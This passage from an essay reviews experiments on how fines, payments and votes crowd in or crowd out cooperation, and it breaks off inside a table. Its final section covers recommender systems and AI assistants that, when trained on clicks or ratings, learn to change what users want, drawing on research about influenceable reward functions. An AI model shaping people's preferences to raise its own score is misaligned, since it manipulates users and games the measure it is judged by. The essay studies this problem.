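Part of the effect came from students' beliefs about what others would give. Under the demanding rule, they expected others to give 14.7 tokens, compared with about 9 under the other two rules, and many people give more when they expect others to. But the students also said how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. These answers averaged 7.8 tokens with no minimum and 12.6 with the minimum of 16, so the rule also made students more willing to give for any given contribution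 by others. That suggests a change in preferences, though students may have wanted to please an experimenter who had told them what to give. Each rule was also tested in only one session, so something particular to that session could have affected the result.

Galbiati and Vertova (2014), in *How laws affect behavior*, tested the obligation and the inspections separately and together. Fluet and Galbiati (2016), in *Lois et normes*, a review of such experiments, give the approximate results:

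| Required minimum | Chance of inspection | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% |
| None | 1 in 12 | 40% |
| 80% | None | 56% |
| 80% | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 80% | 1 in 12 | 74% |

Inspections alone did not increase how much students gave, while the obligation alone increased it by 16 percentage points. If these effects had added up, students would have given 56 percent under both, but they gave 74 percent. The extra 18 points are crowding in. The effect was categorical, meaning that it depended on whether there was a chance of inspection and not on how large that chance was, since a 1 percent chance worked as well as one eight times greater. Even a token check may convince people that a requirement is serious and that others will follow it.

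The effect may not last. In the repeated game in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008), a minimum contribution of 80 percent raised first-round contributions from 45 to 66 percent, but contributions then declined. Raising the minimum partway through revived them only temporarily. Outside the laboratory, a weakly enforced duty can affect behaviour for longer. Fluet and Galbiati cite a study in which turnout fell significantly after Swiss cantons abolished a legal duty to vote, even though the fine for not voting had been only symbolic.

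Policies that require people to contribute to a public good may reduce total contributions if the required minimum is too low. Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, let people spend part of their money on offsetting carbon emissions, first freely and then with a compulsory minimum of 10 or 30 percent. People who had given more than the minimum gave less once it applied. The 10 percent minimum lowered total contributions, while the 30 percent minimum raised them because it forced more of the people who had given little to give more.

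Some of this decline might have occurred anyway. People who are unusually generous once tend to be less generous the next time, and because everyone faced a minimum in the second stage, no comparison group shows what people would have given in a second free choice. But the result is consistent with the Italian games, where minimums of 20 and 40 percent, at or below what students already gave, had no clear effect on contributions. Before setting a legal minimum, a government should find out how much people do without one.

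### Penalties that people choose or impose themselves

A vote can show people that others support a rule. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, tested this with 102 students in Switzerland, who played a public goods game in groups of three. Each player had 20 points, and every point contributed returned half a point to each member of the group. Anyone who contributed less than all 20 points paid a fine. Keeping all 20 points earned a player 10 more than contributing them, so a fine of 14 points would deter a selfish player but a fine of 4 would not.

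In some groups the experimenters imposed the fine, and in others the players voted on it:

| Fine | Contributions if imposed | If accepted by vote | If rejected by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | | |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The small fine had no statistically significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher when players had accepted it in a vote. Cooperative people might have been more likely to vote for the fine, which would make the vote look more effective than it was. But when a group accepted the small fine, those who had voted against it gave 68 percent, slightly more than the 62 percent from those who had voted for it. When a group rejected it, supporters and opponents alike gave little.

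The vote seems to have worked mainly by changing expectations. Players expected the other two to give about a quarter of their points if neither had voted for the fine, and nearly all if both had. This would raise contributions from conditional cooperators without changing how much they valued cooperation.

However, a government that holds a referendum may lose it. Sixty students voted on each fine. For the small fine, 36 ended up in groups that accepted it and 24 in groups that did not. Contributions averaged 47 percent across all 60 students, still better than the 38 percent under the imposed fine. For the large fine, 45 students ended up in groups that accepted it and 15 in groups that did not, and contributions averaged 76 percent, well below the 93 percent when it was imposed. Voting therefore raised average contributions only when the fine was too weak to work by itself.

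Abraham and colleagues found no benefit from letting groups vote on their minimum contribution. Participants could choose only between a low minimum and a high one, so someone who voted for the low one might have wanted no minimum at all. Of the three earlier experiments with minimum contributions that they cite, only one found that letting players set the minimum raised contributions substantially.

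Players can also impose penalties directly. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a stage to the public goods game in which players saw what each person had given and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Many players paid to punish strangers they would not meet again, which selfish players would never do, and contributions rose. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes regard such fines as a source of crowding in, because players who pay to fine a free rider show that they support cooperation and are not trying to profit.

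Fear of the fine could also explain the rise. Fluet and Galbiati describe a cleaner experiment, in which players could send one another points that expressed disapproval but cost nobody anything. Contributions still rose, but only temporarily. In another experiment, contributions stayed high only if punishment cost the punisher little and the target a lot. Disapproval alone may therefore be enough to start cooperation but not to maintain it.

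### Outside fines where people already cooperate

A fine imposed from outside may disrupt cooperation that people have built themselves. Kranton describes a game that Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran with Colombian villagers, who decided how much to take from an imaginary forest. At first the villagers took much less than selfish players would have. The researchers then let some groups talk and, in other groups, introduced a fine for taking too much.

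Talking slightly reduced the amount villagers took. The fine looked successful in the early rounds, when it also reduced the amount taken, but villagers then took more and more until they reached the selfish level, well above where they had started.

This conflicts with Cardenas's other game, in which the presence of a fine seemed to strengthen villagers' restraint, so the two games do not show that outside fines generally destroy local cooperation. They do give officials a reason to find out how people manage a shared resource before regulating it, and to keep checking how they manage it afterwards. Tyran and Feld cite a study of 48 irrigation systems in India, which were better maintained where farmers said most of them had helped write the rules. That may be because local rules get more support, or because farmers who already cooperate well are more likely to write their own.

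### Payments in goods and to communities

Gifts may seem less like wages than cash does. In Bolivia, the conservation organization Fundación Natura offers landowners goods such as fruit trees, beekeeping equipment and barbed wire if they protect forest and keep cattle away from rivers. At information meetings, its staff compare the agreements to local customs of returning favors. *In-kind conservation payments crowd in environmental values* (Grillos, Bottazzi and colleagues, 2019) reports on a trial in which the organization offered agreements in 65 villages chosen at random from 129. Each three-year agreement brought goods worth $100, plus $1 to $10 for each hectare protected.

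The researchers surveyed households before the program and five years later, asking which two of seven values were most important to teach children. At first, 41 percent chose protecting the environment. The program raised this share by 20 percentage points, or by 28 when the researchers compared households with similar characteristics.

This is unusually direct evidence that a program with material rewards can strengthen values, but it does not show that goods work better than cash, because no village received cash. The goods may not have caused the change. In the chosen villages, environmental values also became more common among households that had signed no agreement and received nothing, though the increase was larger among those that had signed. Grillos and colleagues conclude that the meetings were at least part of the cause.

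The result also comes from only 333 households, because the researchers dropped the questions about values from part of the second survey. Villagers may have learned at the meetings which answer sounded best. Other studies of the same trial found no improvement in water quality and little effect on deforestation, even though stated values changed.

The program may have affected other values too. People in the chosen villages became more likely to agree that those who work more should earn more. They also became less likely to choose sharing as a value for children, though this result disappeared when the researchers compared similar households. People could choose only two values, so if more of them chose the environment, fewer had to choose something else.

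Rewarding a whole community might avoid encouraging individualism. *Payments for environmental services supported social capital while increasing land management*, a study of Mexico's federal conservation program, found that communal payments helped maintain the relationships and institutions through which people cooperate. But Grillos and colleagues point out that the benefits of communal payments can go to powerful local families.

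### Recognition and good alternatives

A non-monetary reward can show people that their work matters without putting a price on it. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024) assigned 245 pairs of high school students to different rewards for collecting charitable donations. Some pairs received a payment worth 1 percent of what they collected, some 10 percent, and some nothing. The rest received public recognition and heard more about the importance of the task. The researchers told students that the payments did not come from the charities, so students had no reason to think they were taking money from people in need.

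Students who received 1 percent collected less than students who received nothing, which replicates a well-known result of Gneezy and Rustichini's in a larger sample. Students who received recognition collected more than any other group. But they also heard more about why the task mattered, so the experiment does not show whether the recognition or the explanation led them to collect more. Recognition works partly through reputation, so it may do little to encourage acts that nobody sees. Rewards without personal gain are also not always better than cash. In the Swedish vaccination trial, $20 in cash had a lasting effect, but a $20 donation to charity did not.

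Another proposal is to give people a good alternative before restricting what they do now. The evidence is indirect. Irish shoppers could easily replace plastic bags with cloth ones, and Germans were least control-averse about short flights, perhaps because they could take a train. A city could test the idea by improving bus services a year before restricting cars in some districts, and on the day the restriction begins in others. If people who had already begun to use the bus resented the restriction less, that would suggest that the timing of the improvement matters as well as the improvement itself.

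### Why a moral message may fail

In Schmelz and Bowles's climate survey, neither a text about free riding nor one about shared moral duty made Germans more willing to accept enforced limits. But the Italian students gave more when there was a rule that they should, and Bolivian villagers seem to have responded to a message about returning favors.

One likely reason is that the Italian rule named a specific amount, which students used to predict what the rest of their group would give. The German texts gave reasons for a policy but told readers nothing new about how their neighbors would behave. Galbiati and Vertova did not test the effect of giving reasons, so their results are better evidence for stating a clear duty than for explaining it.

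The Italian students could also ignore the rule with little consequence, so compliance was largely voluntary. The Germans had to imagine a ban that the government would enforce. A moral message may work better with a weak penalty, which lets people take some credit for obeying, than with strict enforcement.

Familiarity and trust may matter too. Students have no settled opinion about how many tokens to give, whereas most Germans had heard arguments about meat and cars for years. The Bolivian villagers also heard their message in person, from an organization that was offering them something, while the Germans read theirs on a screen.

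### How to test an incentive before adopting it

The same incentive can succeed in one place and fail in another, so a policymaker should test it on the people it is meant for. In the park example, the town first records how many hours residents already give, before mentioning payment. It also measures their values by letting them donate part of a small sum anonymously to an environmental charity. It finds that half the residents are devoted and half are indifferent.

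The town then chooses neighborhoods at random to receive no payment, 20 cents an hour, $2 or $4. Using whole neighborhoods means that residents are less likely to resent a neighbor who is paid more. The results, with invented numbers, are in hours per month:

| Payment per hour | Indifferent residents | Devoted residents | Devoted residents under separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
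| 20 cents | 4.2 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| $2 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| $4 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |

Comparing no payment with the 20-cent payment detects categorical crowding. Twenty cents is too little to affect anyone's costs much, so the loss of about 3 hours among devoted residents must come from the presence of payment. If the town had tested only $2, the overall average would have stayed at 10 hours and hidden this loss.

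To check whether a tiny payment is insulting in a way that a larger one is not, the town can extend a line through the results for $2 and $4 back to zero, as with the German students' bonuses. Here the line reaches 13 hours at zero, which matches the result for 20 cents, so the loss does not depend on the payment being tiny.

Researchers can detect marginal crowding by comparing the larger payments with one another. Raising the payment from $2 to $4 adds 2 hours among indifferent residents, who have few social preferences to lose, but only 1 hour among devoted ones. Marginal crowding therefore seems to halve the effect of each extra dollar on devoted residents. However, devoted residents might respond less because they have little free time left. To test this, the town could also make the work easier in some neighborhoods by supplying better tools. If devoted residents respond to easier work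 as strongly as indifferent ones do, lack of time is not the explanation.

Measuring people's values again during a policy can reveal a problem that their behavior does not show. Chervier, Le Velly and Ezzine De Blas surveyed 205 participants in a conservation payment program and 120 people in similar villages without one. The program led people to value the forest more for money and less for subsistence. Participants who emphasized money were more likely to say that they would break the conservation rules if payments ended. What people say they will do is an uncertain guide, but their behavior while they were being paid could not have shown this risk.

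To detect lasting change, the town ends the payments after a year in half of the paid neighborhoods, again chosen at random, and compares them with those it never paid. If devoted residents return to 16 hours, their preferences were state-dependent, but if they stay near 13, the loss has persisted without the payments. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022), in *Ending Ecoservices Payments Does Not Crowd Out Lab-in-the-field Forest Conservation*, used this design in a Colombian conservation game and found that contributions at worst fell back to their earlier level.

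A lasting fall in hours could still reflect a change in what residents believe about their neighbors, not in what they value. To distinguish the two, the town can use Galbiati and Vertova's method and ask residents how much they would do for each level of effort by their neighbors. If their answers match those in the neighborhoods that were never paid, residents probably now expect their neighbors to do less, and the town could publicize how much people still do. If residents would now do less at every level, and also donate less when nobody can see them, the payment has probably changed what they value. The town should then measure again some months later, before extending the payment to everyone, in case the loss fades.

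## Whether governments should shape what citizens value

A town can use a trial to find out whether a payment changes what its residents value, but not to decide whether it should change their values. A government might prefer not to influence values at all, but policies with unrelated aims can still change them.

In the late 1990s, Peru began giving highland farmers individual titles to their land, which they could sell or borrow against. Some villages kept joint ownership because an earlier military government had registered them as joint owners. Bowles describes how Ragnhild Haugli Braaten compared 570 people from the two kinds of village. Farmers with individual titles gave fewer than half as many days as joint owners to the work parties that maintain irrigation canals and roads. In a public goods game, men from the jointly owned villages contributed over a third more than men from the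 others, though women from both kinds of village contributed similar amounts. The titles weren't assigned at random, so the villages may have differed beforehand, but they had similar incomes, literacy and stated trust.

Keeping joint ownership everywhere would not have been neutral either, since it may have helped sustain the habit of cooperation. *The Trouble with Incentives*, Halikias's 2016 review of Bowles's *The Moral Economy*, quotes the philosopher John Rawls's remark that an economic system is also "a way of creating and fashioning wants in the future".

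Governments can't avoid affecting what citizens value, but that doesn't mean they should try to shape it. A government may know that a new road will change where people live without having a view about where they ought to live. Bowles argues for deliberately shaping values on grounds of efficiency.

### Bowles's dilemma for the lawmaker

Bowles argues that no set of rules can meet three conditions at once. The outcome must be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. People must be free to stay out. The rules must also work whatever people care about, even if they are greedy and deceitful. Bowles calls the conflict among these conditions the "liberal trilemma". If rules could meet all three, losing social preferences would do no economic harm.

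For example, suppose a bicycle is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to its seller, and the same is true for a buyer, but each knows only their own value. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. A seller who values the bicycle at $45 does best to ask for $55, and a buyer who values it at $60 does best to offer about $48. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them better off by a total of $15.

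Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the voluntary procedure that does best on average in this case produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. Under this procedure, 56 percent of worthwhile sales go ahead, and they capture 84 percent of the possible gains. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that the other sales are lost because people reveal their true values only if they benefit from doing so, and the gains from trade are too small to reward both sides for it. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile sale to happen would have to pay each pair about $17, which equals the pair's average gain from efficient trade.

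The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets out the wider results that Bowles relies on. In 1972, Leonid Hurwicz proved that voluntary rules cannot guarantee efficiency in a standard exchange economy if they must also make honesty each person's best choice whatever others do. This dilemma is much more serious for public goods such as clean air than for market goods such as wheat. In a market, the efficiency loss shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite found that if everyone must agree before a public project starts, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows that they could all gain.

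A lawmaker can resolve the conflict between these conditions by giving up one of them. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed rules that are fully efficient if participation is compulsory. Many economists instead accept some inefficiency and look for the best outcome possible given how people respond to incentives. Bowles would relax the requirement that rules work for any preferences, since honest traders would complete the bicycle sale whenever the buyer values the bicycle more than the seller does.

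Instead of shaping values, governments could compel people to contribute, as they already do by taxing them to pay for public goods. But Bowles (2014) argues in *Nicolò Machiavelli and the Origins of Mechanism Design* that a liberal society limits what a lawmaker can know and how harshly the law can punish. Suppose ten programmers share the value of their work equally. Each gets only a tenth of what an extra hour adds, so they all work too little. A manager who can't see who is working hard could pay each of them the value of the whole team's output minus $900,000. If output averages $1 million, each earns $100,000 on average and gains the full value of any extra effort. If bad luck cuts output to $800,000, each owes $100,000. Few people would sign such a contract, and many could not pay if the state forced them into it.

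Bowles's lawmaker therefore needs both incentives and social preferences, because neither incentives nor goodwill among strangers is ever enough on its own. The dilemma is that some incentives weaken social preferences.

The mathematics shows only that incentives fall short. Whether they also do damage depends on disputed evidence about crowding out, and whether better citizens would make up the shortfall is a separate question. Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, prove that groups of three or more people with social preferences can reach efficient outcomes through voluntary rules that need no outside money. Because these rules work with the preferences people already have, the result supports protecting social preferences more than creating new ones. More altruism doesn't always help. In one public goods game, Bowles and colleagues found that altruists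 contributed more but left others to pay for punishing free riders.

### Neutrality and paternalism

Many liberals think the state should stay neutral between ways of life and should not try to improve its citizens' characters, partly because they object to paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. But most of the values Bowles wants to protect benefit other people. A campaign that persuades drivers to care about their neighbors' lungs isn't paternalist, though it may be objectionable for other reasons.

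The harder problem is whether a government can shape values while staying neutral between ways of life. One reply is that honesty and keeping promises help people pursue almost any way of life, so a government can encourage them without taking sides. Halikias finds this too modest, arguing that if institutions shape people's deepest assumptions, lawmakers need "a fairly thick underlying vision of the human good". That goes beyond the evidence, since a payment that makes people less willing to tend a park has hardly reshaped their deepest assumptions. But the first reply doesn't cover a government that wants people to eat less meat or care more about future generations. That government has to defend a particular value, and a citizen who rejects it can fairly complain that the state has taken sides.

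Some thinkers have also defended self-interest as safer than virtue. Halikias cites the economist Albert Hirschman's history of early arguments for capitalism. Their proponents hoped commerce would displace heroic virtue, because appeals to virtue so often ended in bloodshed. Bowles notes that war caused a larger share of European deaths in the seventeenth century than in any other century on record. He accepts that patriotism and solidarity can turn into intolerance, and that nobody yet knows what a constitution for "knaves, saints and zealots" would look like. This is a large gap in a theory that relies on lawmakers to cultivate public spirit.

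### Who decides what a good citizen is

Bowles addresses his advice to an imaginary wise lawmaker named after Aristotle. Dix (2017), in *Incentivizing Wisely*, points out that the advice looks different when a real politician's name replaces Aristotle's. Rulers could define good citizenship as loyalty to themselves.

This fear has some historical support. Bowles himself describes East Germany's efforts to create a less selfish citizen. In a later experiment, adults born there cheated for money twice as often as adults born in West Germany. The comparison can't separate the effect of moral education from that of shortages and surveillance, but it gives no sign that the education worked.

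A reviewer in Boston Review objects that the citizens in Bowles's book never take part in ruling. Aristotle thought a citizen must know how to rule as well as obey, so a lawmaker who manages people's values without involving them resembles Plato's philosopher king more than Aristotle's legislator. The reviewer also draws on Hannah Arendt, who saw citizens acting together as the essence of politics, and on Bonnie Honig, who warned against replacing political conflict with administration. On this view, people become public-spirited by governing themselves, for example in worker cooperatives or in meetings where residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. Much of the reviewer's support for these examples comes from people who organize or promote them.

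An experiment in Providence, Rhode Island, offers better evidence. Before playing a public goods game, groups voted on whether players could punish one another, and whom. No group ever let players punish high contributors, but most eventually let them punish low contributors, and contributions were high once they did. In similar games without a vote, players in some cities often punished high contributors.

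Voting may therefore prevent some abuses, but everyone in these groups stood to gain from the same rule. A real majority might define a good citizen by religion or family life, and its vote would protect a minority no better than a ruler's decree would. Self-government answers the objection only if citizens also have rights that a majority cannot remove.

Dix also asks how much a state would have to learn about its citizens to avoid provoking distrust. Anonymous sample surveys may be enough to design a fine, but a state that tracked the values of named individuals would give them good reason to distrust it.

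### Designing for the worst case

Supporters of Hume's maxim about knaves can accept that most people are decent and still want laws that protect everyone from the few who are not.

The strength of this defense depends on how many decent people the protection alienates and how much harm a knave can do. Suppose that 5 of an office's 100 employees each pad their expenses by $1,000 a year. A strict rule on receipts would limit padding to $200 per person, cutting the loss from $5,000 to $1,000. If the rule offends honest employees, some may start padding their expenses by $200 too. The office still gains if fewer than 20 do so. If a single cheat could take $1 million without the rule, the rule would be worth having even if all 100 employees padded their expenses by $200.

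Penalties for selfish people can also help decent people to keep cooperating. Students at Hokkaido University cooperated more in a public goods game when they knew that other players would pay a penalty for giving too little, even though they faced no penalty themselves. Bowles infers that they wanted to cooperate but feared that others would exploit them.

The law can also treat individuals and corporations differently. The legal scholar Lynn Stout argues that individuals who injure others may not need to pay the full cost, because conscience already makes most people careful. Corporations may need to pay more, since their managers have a duty to maximize profits.

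### Whether the evidence can guide law

Bowles imagines how the day-care centers in Haifa might have announced their fine. A council of parents would thank everyone for being punctual and offer 500 shekels for three months without a late pick-up. Late parents would pay 1,000 shekels publicly at the holiday party, unless a committee accepted their excuse. Such an announcement may work in some towns but seem absurd in others. Kranton asks whether these centers have a council of parents or a holiday party, and whether parents in Haifa would tolerate public shaming.

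Recruitment campaigns for health workers illustrate her point. In Zambia, people who answered an advertisement about career advancement did much better work than those who answered one about serving the community. In Uganda, emphasizing the maximum salary attracted more applicants, but they were less socially motivated.

Kranton concludes that economists should study local norms through surveys, interviews and fieldwork before they design a policy. Dix wonders why a lawmaker should then take "the long detour through the laboratory" at all. Laboratory games can still suggest reactions to look for, such as resentment of an unfair demand, even if they can't show how common those reactions will be in Haifa.

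The objection applies equally to confident predictions of crowding out and to the assumption of separability. A lawmaker who ignores values until the evidence is conclusive is assuming separability, which is also a general claim about human behavior, and many experiments contradict it.

### Which preferences should judge the policy

Even a lawmaker who could predict exactly how a policy would change people's values would need a standard for judging the change. Suppose the 100 households of a village maintain their irrigation canal together, each working eight hours a month. They could keep this custom, let households pay a fee to skip half the work, or use tax money to hire a contractor.

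Villagers compare the options by how they would spend those eight hours, leaving aside the cost of the fee and the tax. They now value an hour of shared work at 3 points, because they enjoy the company and take pride in the canal, and an hour of free time at 2. Once people can pay instead of working, they gradually come to see the work as a chore worth 1 point an hour. A third standard is the number of households with reliable water, regardless of either set of values. The fee pays for better materials, while the contractor overlooks small leaks.

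| Option | Points by the old values | Points by the new values | Households with reliable water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the custom | 24 | 8 | 80 |
| Fee to skip half the work | 20 | 12 | 90 |
| Contractor | 16 | 16 | 70 |

The custom is better by the old values. Using those values as the standard respects the people who make the decision, but it lets them overrule children who will grow up to want something else. It also gives special authority to values that earlier policies helped to form. A generation with strong prejudices could use this standard to reject a reform that its grandchildren would be grateful for.

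People with the new values would prefer the contractor. Judging the choice by those values respects the people who will live with the result, but it commits the village to approving any policy that makes people like it enough, even indoctrination. It also may not settle the question, because the villagers will be content with whichever they choose. If they keep the custom, their values won't change and they will go on preferring it.

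Judging policies by the supply of water favors the fee, even though it is nobody's first choice under either set of values. Somebody has to choose such a standard and justify it to people who disagree, just as Hwang and Bowles must justify having their planner ignore the pleasure of giving. This is easier when the standard is water, which everyone needs, than when it is a full account of the good life.

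A compromise is to start from people's own preferences but exclude objectionable ones, such as a wish to see others suffer. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses this as "laundering preferences". Laundering would not help the village, because neither enjoying company nor enjoying free time is objectionable. If the villagers can't agree on a standard, the fee is a reasonable hedge, since it provides the most water and ranks second by both the old and the new values.

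### Consent and reversibility

Asking citizens first would make it harder for rulers to reshape values in secret. Kranton contrasts the short notice that announced the fine in Haifa with the long public consultation before Ireland's tax on plastic bags. But citizens could give informed consent only if the government told them how the policy might change their values, and the government usually doesn't know.

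Holding a vote doesn't avoid the choice of standard either. If the villagers voted before any change, they would judge by their old values and keep the custom, and children would have no say. If an official hired the contractor anyway and held the vote ten years later, the villagers would vote to keep the contractor. Whoever chooses the date of the vote can therefore choose the result.

A government could also give a policy an expiry date, so that citizens can drop it if they dislike how it changes them. This works well only if preferences are state-dependent, and Bowles warns that policy can leave civic virtues "irreversibly diminished". The village could dismiss its contractor at any time, but after ten years nobody would want to. An earlier review might come before values had changed enough for anyone to notice. Some policies also have material effects that are hard to undo, as when a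 Peruvian farmer sells land that the village once held jointly.

When several villages face the same choice, a government can leave the custom in place in some of them. Some people would then still value the shared work enough to argue for bringing it back elsewhere.

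## AI systems that change what their users want

The villagers deciding how to maintain their canal had to choose whether to judge the result by their old values or their new ones. A company that trains a feed or an AI assistant makes the same choice, often without noticing, when it picks a number for the system to maximize. Feeds commonly rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or keep scrolling, and developers train assistants partly on how people rate their answers. These measures record how users react now. Companies train on them as if they were a stable guide to what users want, although the posts someone sees this month can affect what they click on next month.

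A naive planner makes the same mistake by setting a subsidy as if citizens' values would not change, but may notice because contributions fall short of the forecast. If a feed changes its users so that they click more, however, the company's figures improve and nobody has a reason to look for a problem.

The training method can make this worse. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions and comes to repeat those that earn a higher score, called the reward. If the reward is a user's clicks over several months, training can favor posts that earn few clicks today but turn the user into someone who clicks more later. Naive designers can build such a system without intending to, and it will act like a sophisticated planner whose only goal is clicks.

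### One user over twenty sessions

Suppose a feed can show a user one of two kinds of content, A or B, in each of 20 sessions. The user values a session of A at 1.0 and a session of B at 0.8. After ten sessions of B, the user's tastes change, and they value B at 1.5 and A at 0.5.

If the feed shows only A, nothing changes and the total is 20. If it shows only B, the first ten sessions are worth 0.8 each and the last ten 1.5 each, a total of 23. The comparison changes if the same sessions are valued by the user's initial or final preferences:

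| Preferences used to judge | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | 20 | 23 |
| Those the user started with | 20 | 16 |
| Those the user ends up with | 20 | 30 |

A company that maximizes value at each moment will build a feed that shows only B, while one that goes by the user's initial preferences will build a feed that shows only A, even though both have the facts right. A satisfaction survey after the last session would not show which feed is better, because the user would prefer whichever kind of content the feed had been showing.

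The numbers also don't show whether the change is good. Most people would welcome it if A is celebrity gossip and B is lessons in a language the user has always meant to learn, but few would if A is local news and B is conspiracy videos.

### Reward functions that an AI system can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem into mathematical form. The usual model of an AI system's decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. The paper replaces the single reward function with a separate one for each "cognitive state" θ the user could be in. This state covers the user's preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgments. An action can change both the situation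 and θ.

A designer must then decide which θ should score each step. Two of the possible objectives are

real-time reward = Σ R(xₜ; θₜ)

initial reward = Σ R(xₜ; θ₀)

Here xₜ is what happens at step t, θₜ is the user's state at that step, and θ₀ is their initial state. These are the first two rows of the table above. According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximizes something close to real-time reward, because each click depends on the user's state at that moment.

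Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores 100. The total score becomes positive at the third step, so a system that plans at least that far ahead will always show him conspiracy theories. Under Bob's original preferences, it would be best never to show him this material, but under his later preferences it would be best always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no single way of acting is best by every reward function the user could come to have. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a situation in which the influence seems desirable, so a designer can't always determine the right objective from the mathematics.

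On one definition, a system influences a user if the user's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every way of maximizing it has this effect.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
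| Real-time | The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Can lock users into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, but the system may not affect how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
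| Myopic | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence works at once |
| Privileged | One set the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Scoring an AI system by its users' initial preferences removes the incentive to change those preferences, but it can also reinforce unhealthy ones. For example, if a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

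A system that maximizes initial reward can even push people away from the preferences it is serving. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He hates being a poet once he becomes one, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it serves only his original ambition.

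The last objective in the table avoids taking sides. It permits a system only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could come to have. To apply it to the user of A and B, suppose that without the system they would see ten sessions of each:

| | By initial preferences | By changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sessions of each | 18 | 20 |
| Only A | 20 | 10 |
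| Only B | 16 | 30 |

Showing only A is worse than the even mix according to the changed preferences, and showing only B is worse according to the initial ones. Any other change in the mix fails in the same way, so the feed can do nothing useful under this rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

These examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often this happens with real users. The analysis also assumes that designers know every reward function and how the AI's actions change them. Real designers know much less, so choosing an objective would be harder. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define, since a feed has to show posts in some order.

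### Shorter horizons and penalties

One remedy is to make the system plan less far ahead. In the example of A and B, a system that considered only the next session would always show A, and it would choose B only if it planned for more than 14 sessions. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a user with two possible sets of preferences who cannot go back after changing. If the average real-time reward is higher in the long run after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

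However, planning less far ahead can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait earns a click now but loses the platform some of the user's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead ignores that loss and keeps showing clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon that solves this problem may also reward the system for gradually changing what users want.

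Another remedy is to penalize the changes directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by some of the same researchers, proposes predicting how a recommender will change users' preferences and training it to avoid unwanted changes. They tested this on simulated users, scoring the recommendations by three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used to judge | Without penalty | With penalty |
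|---|---|---|
| Those users had at each moment | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty lowered the recommendations' score by about 30 percent when they were judged by the preferences users held at the time. Judged by users' original preferences, the recommendations went from having slightly negative value to being valuable. The researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users' preferences changed, so the result shows that a penalty can work, but not that anyone could predict real users well enough to apply one.

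The designer also has to decide how large the penalty should be. Showing only B scores 3 points more than showing only A when judged by the user's preferences at each moment, but 4 points less when judged by their initial preferences. If the designer subtracts a penalty for each of those 4 points, the system will choose A only when the penalty exceeds 0.75 per point. No experiment can show whether 0.75 is too high, because that depends on how much the user's earlier preferences ought to count. The same penalty would discourage the language lessons.

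### Switching X's feed on and off

In 2023, users of the social media platform X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

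About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, from similar users who stayed on their original feed:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
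|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

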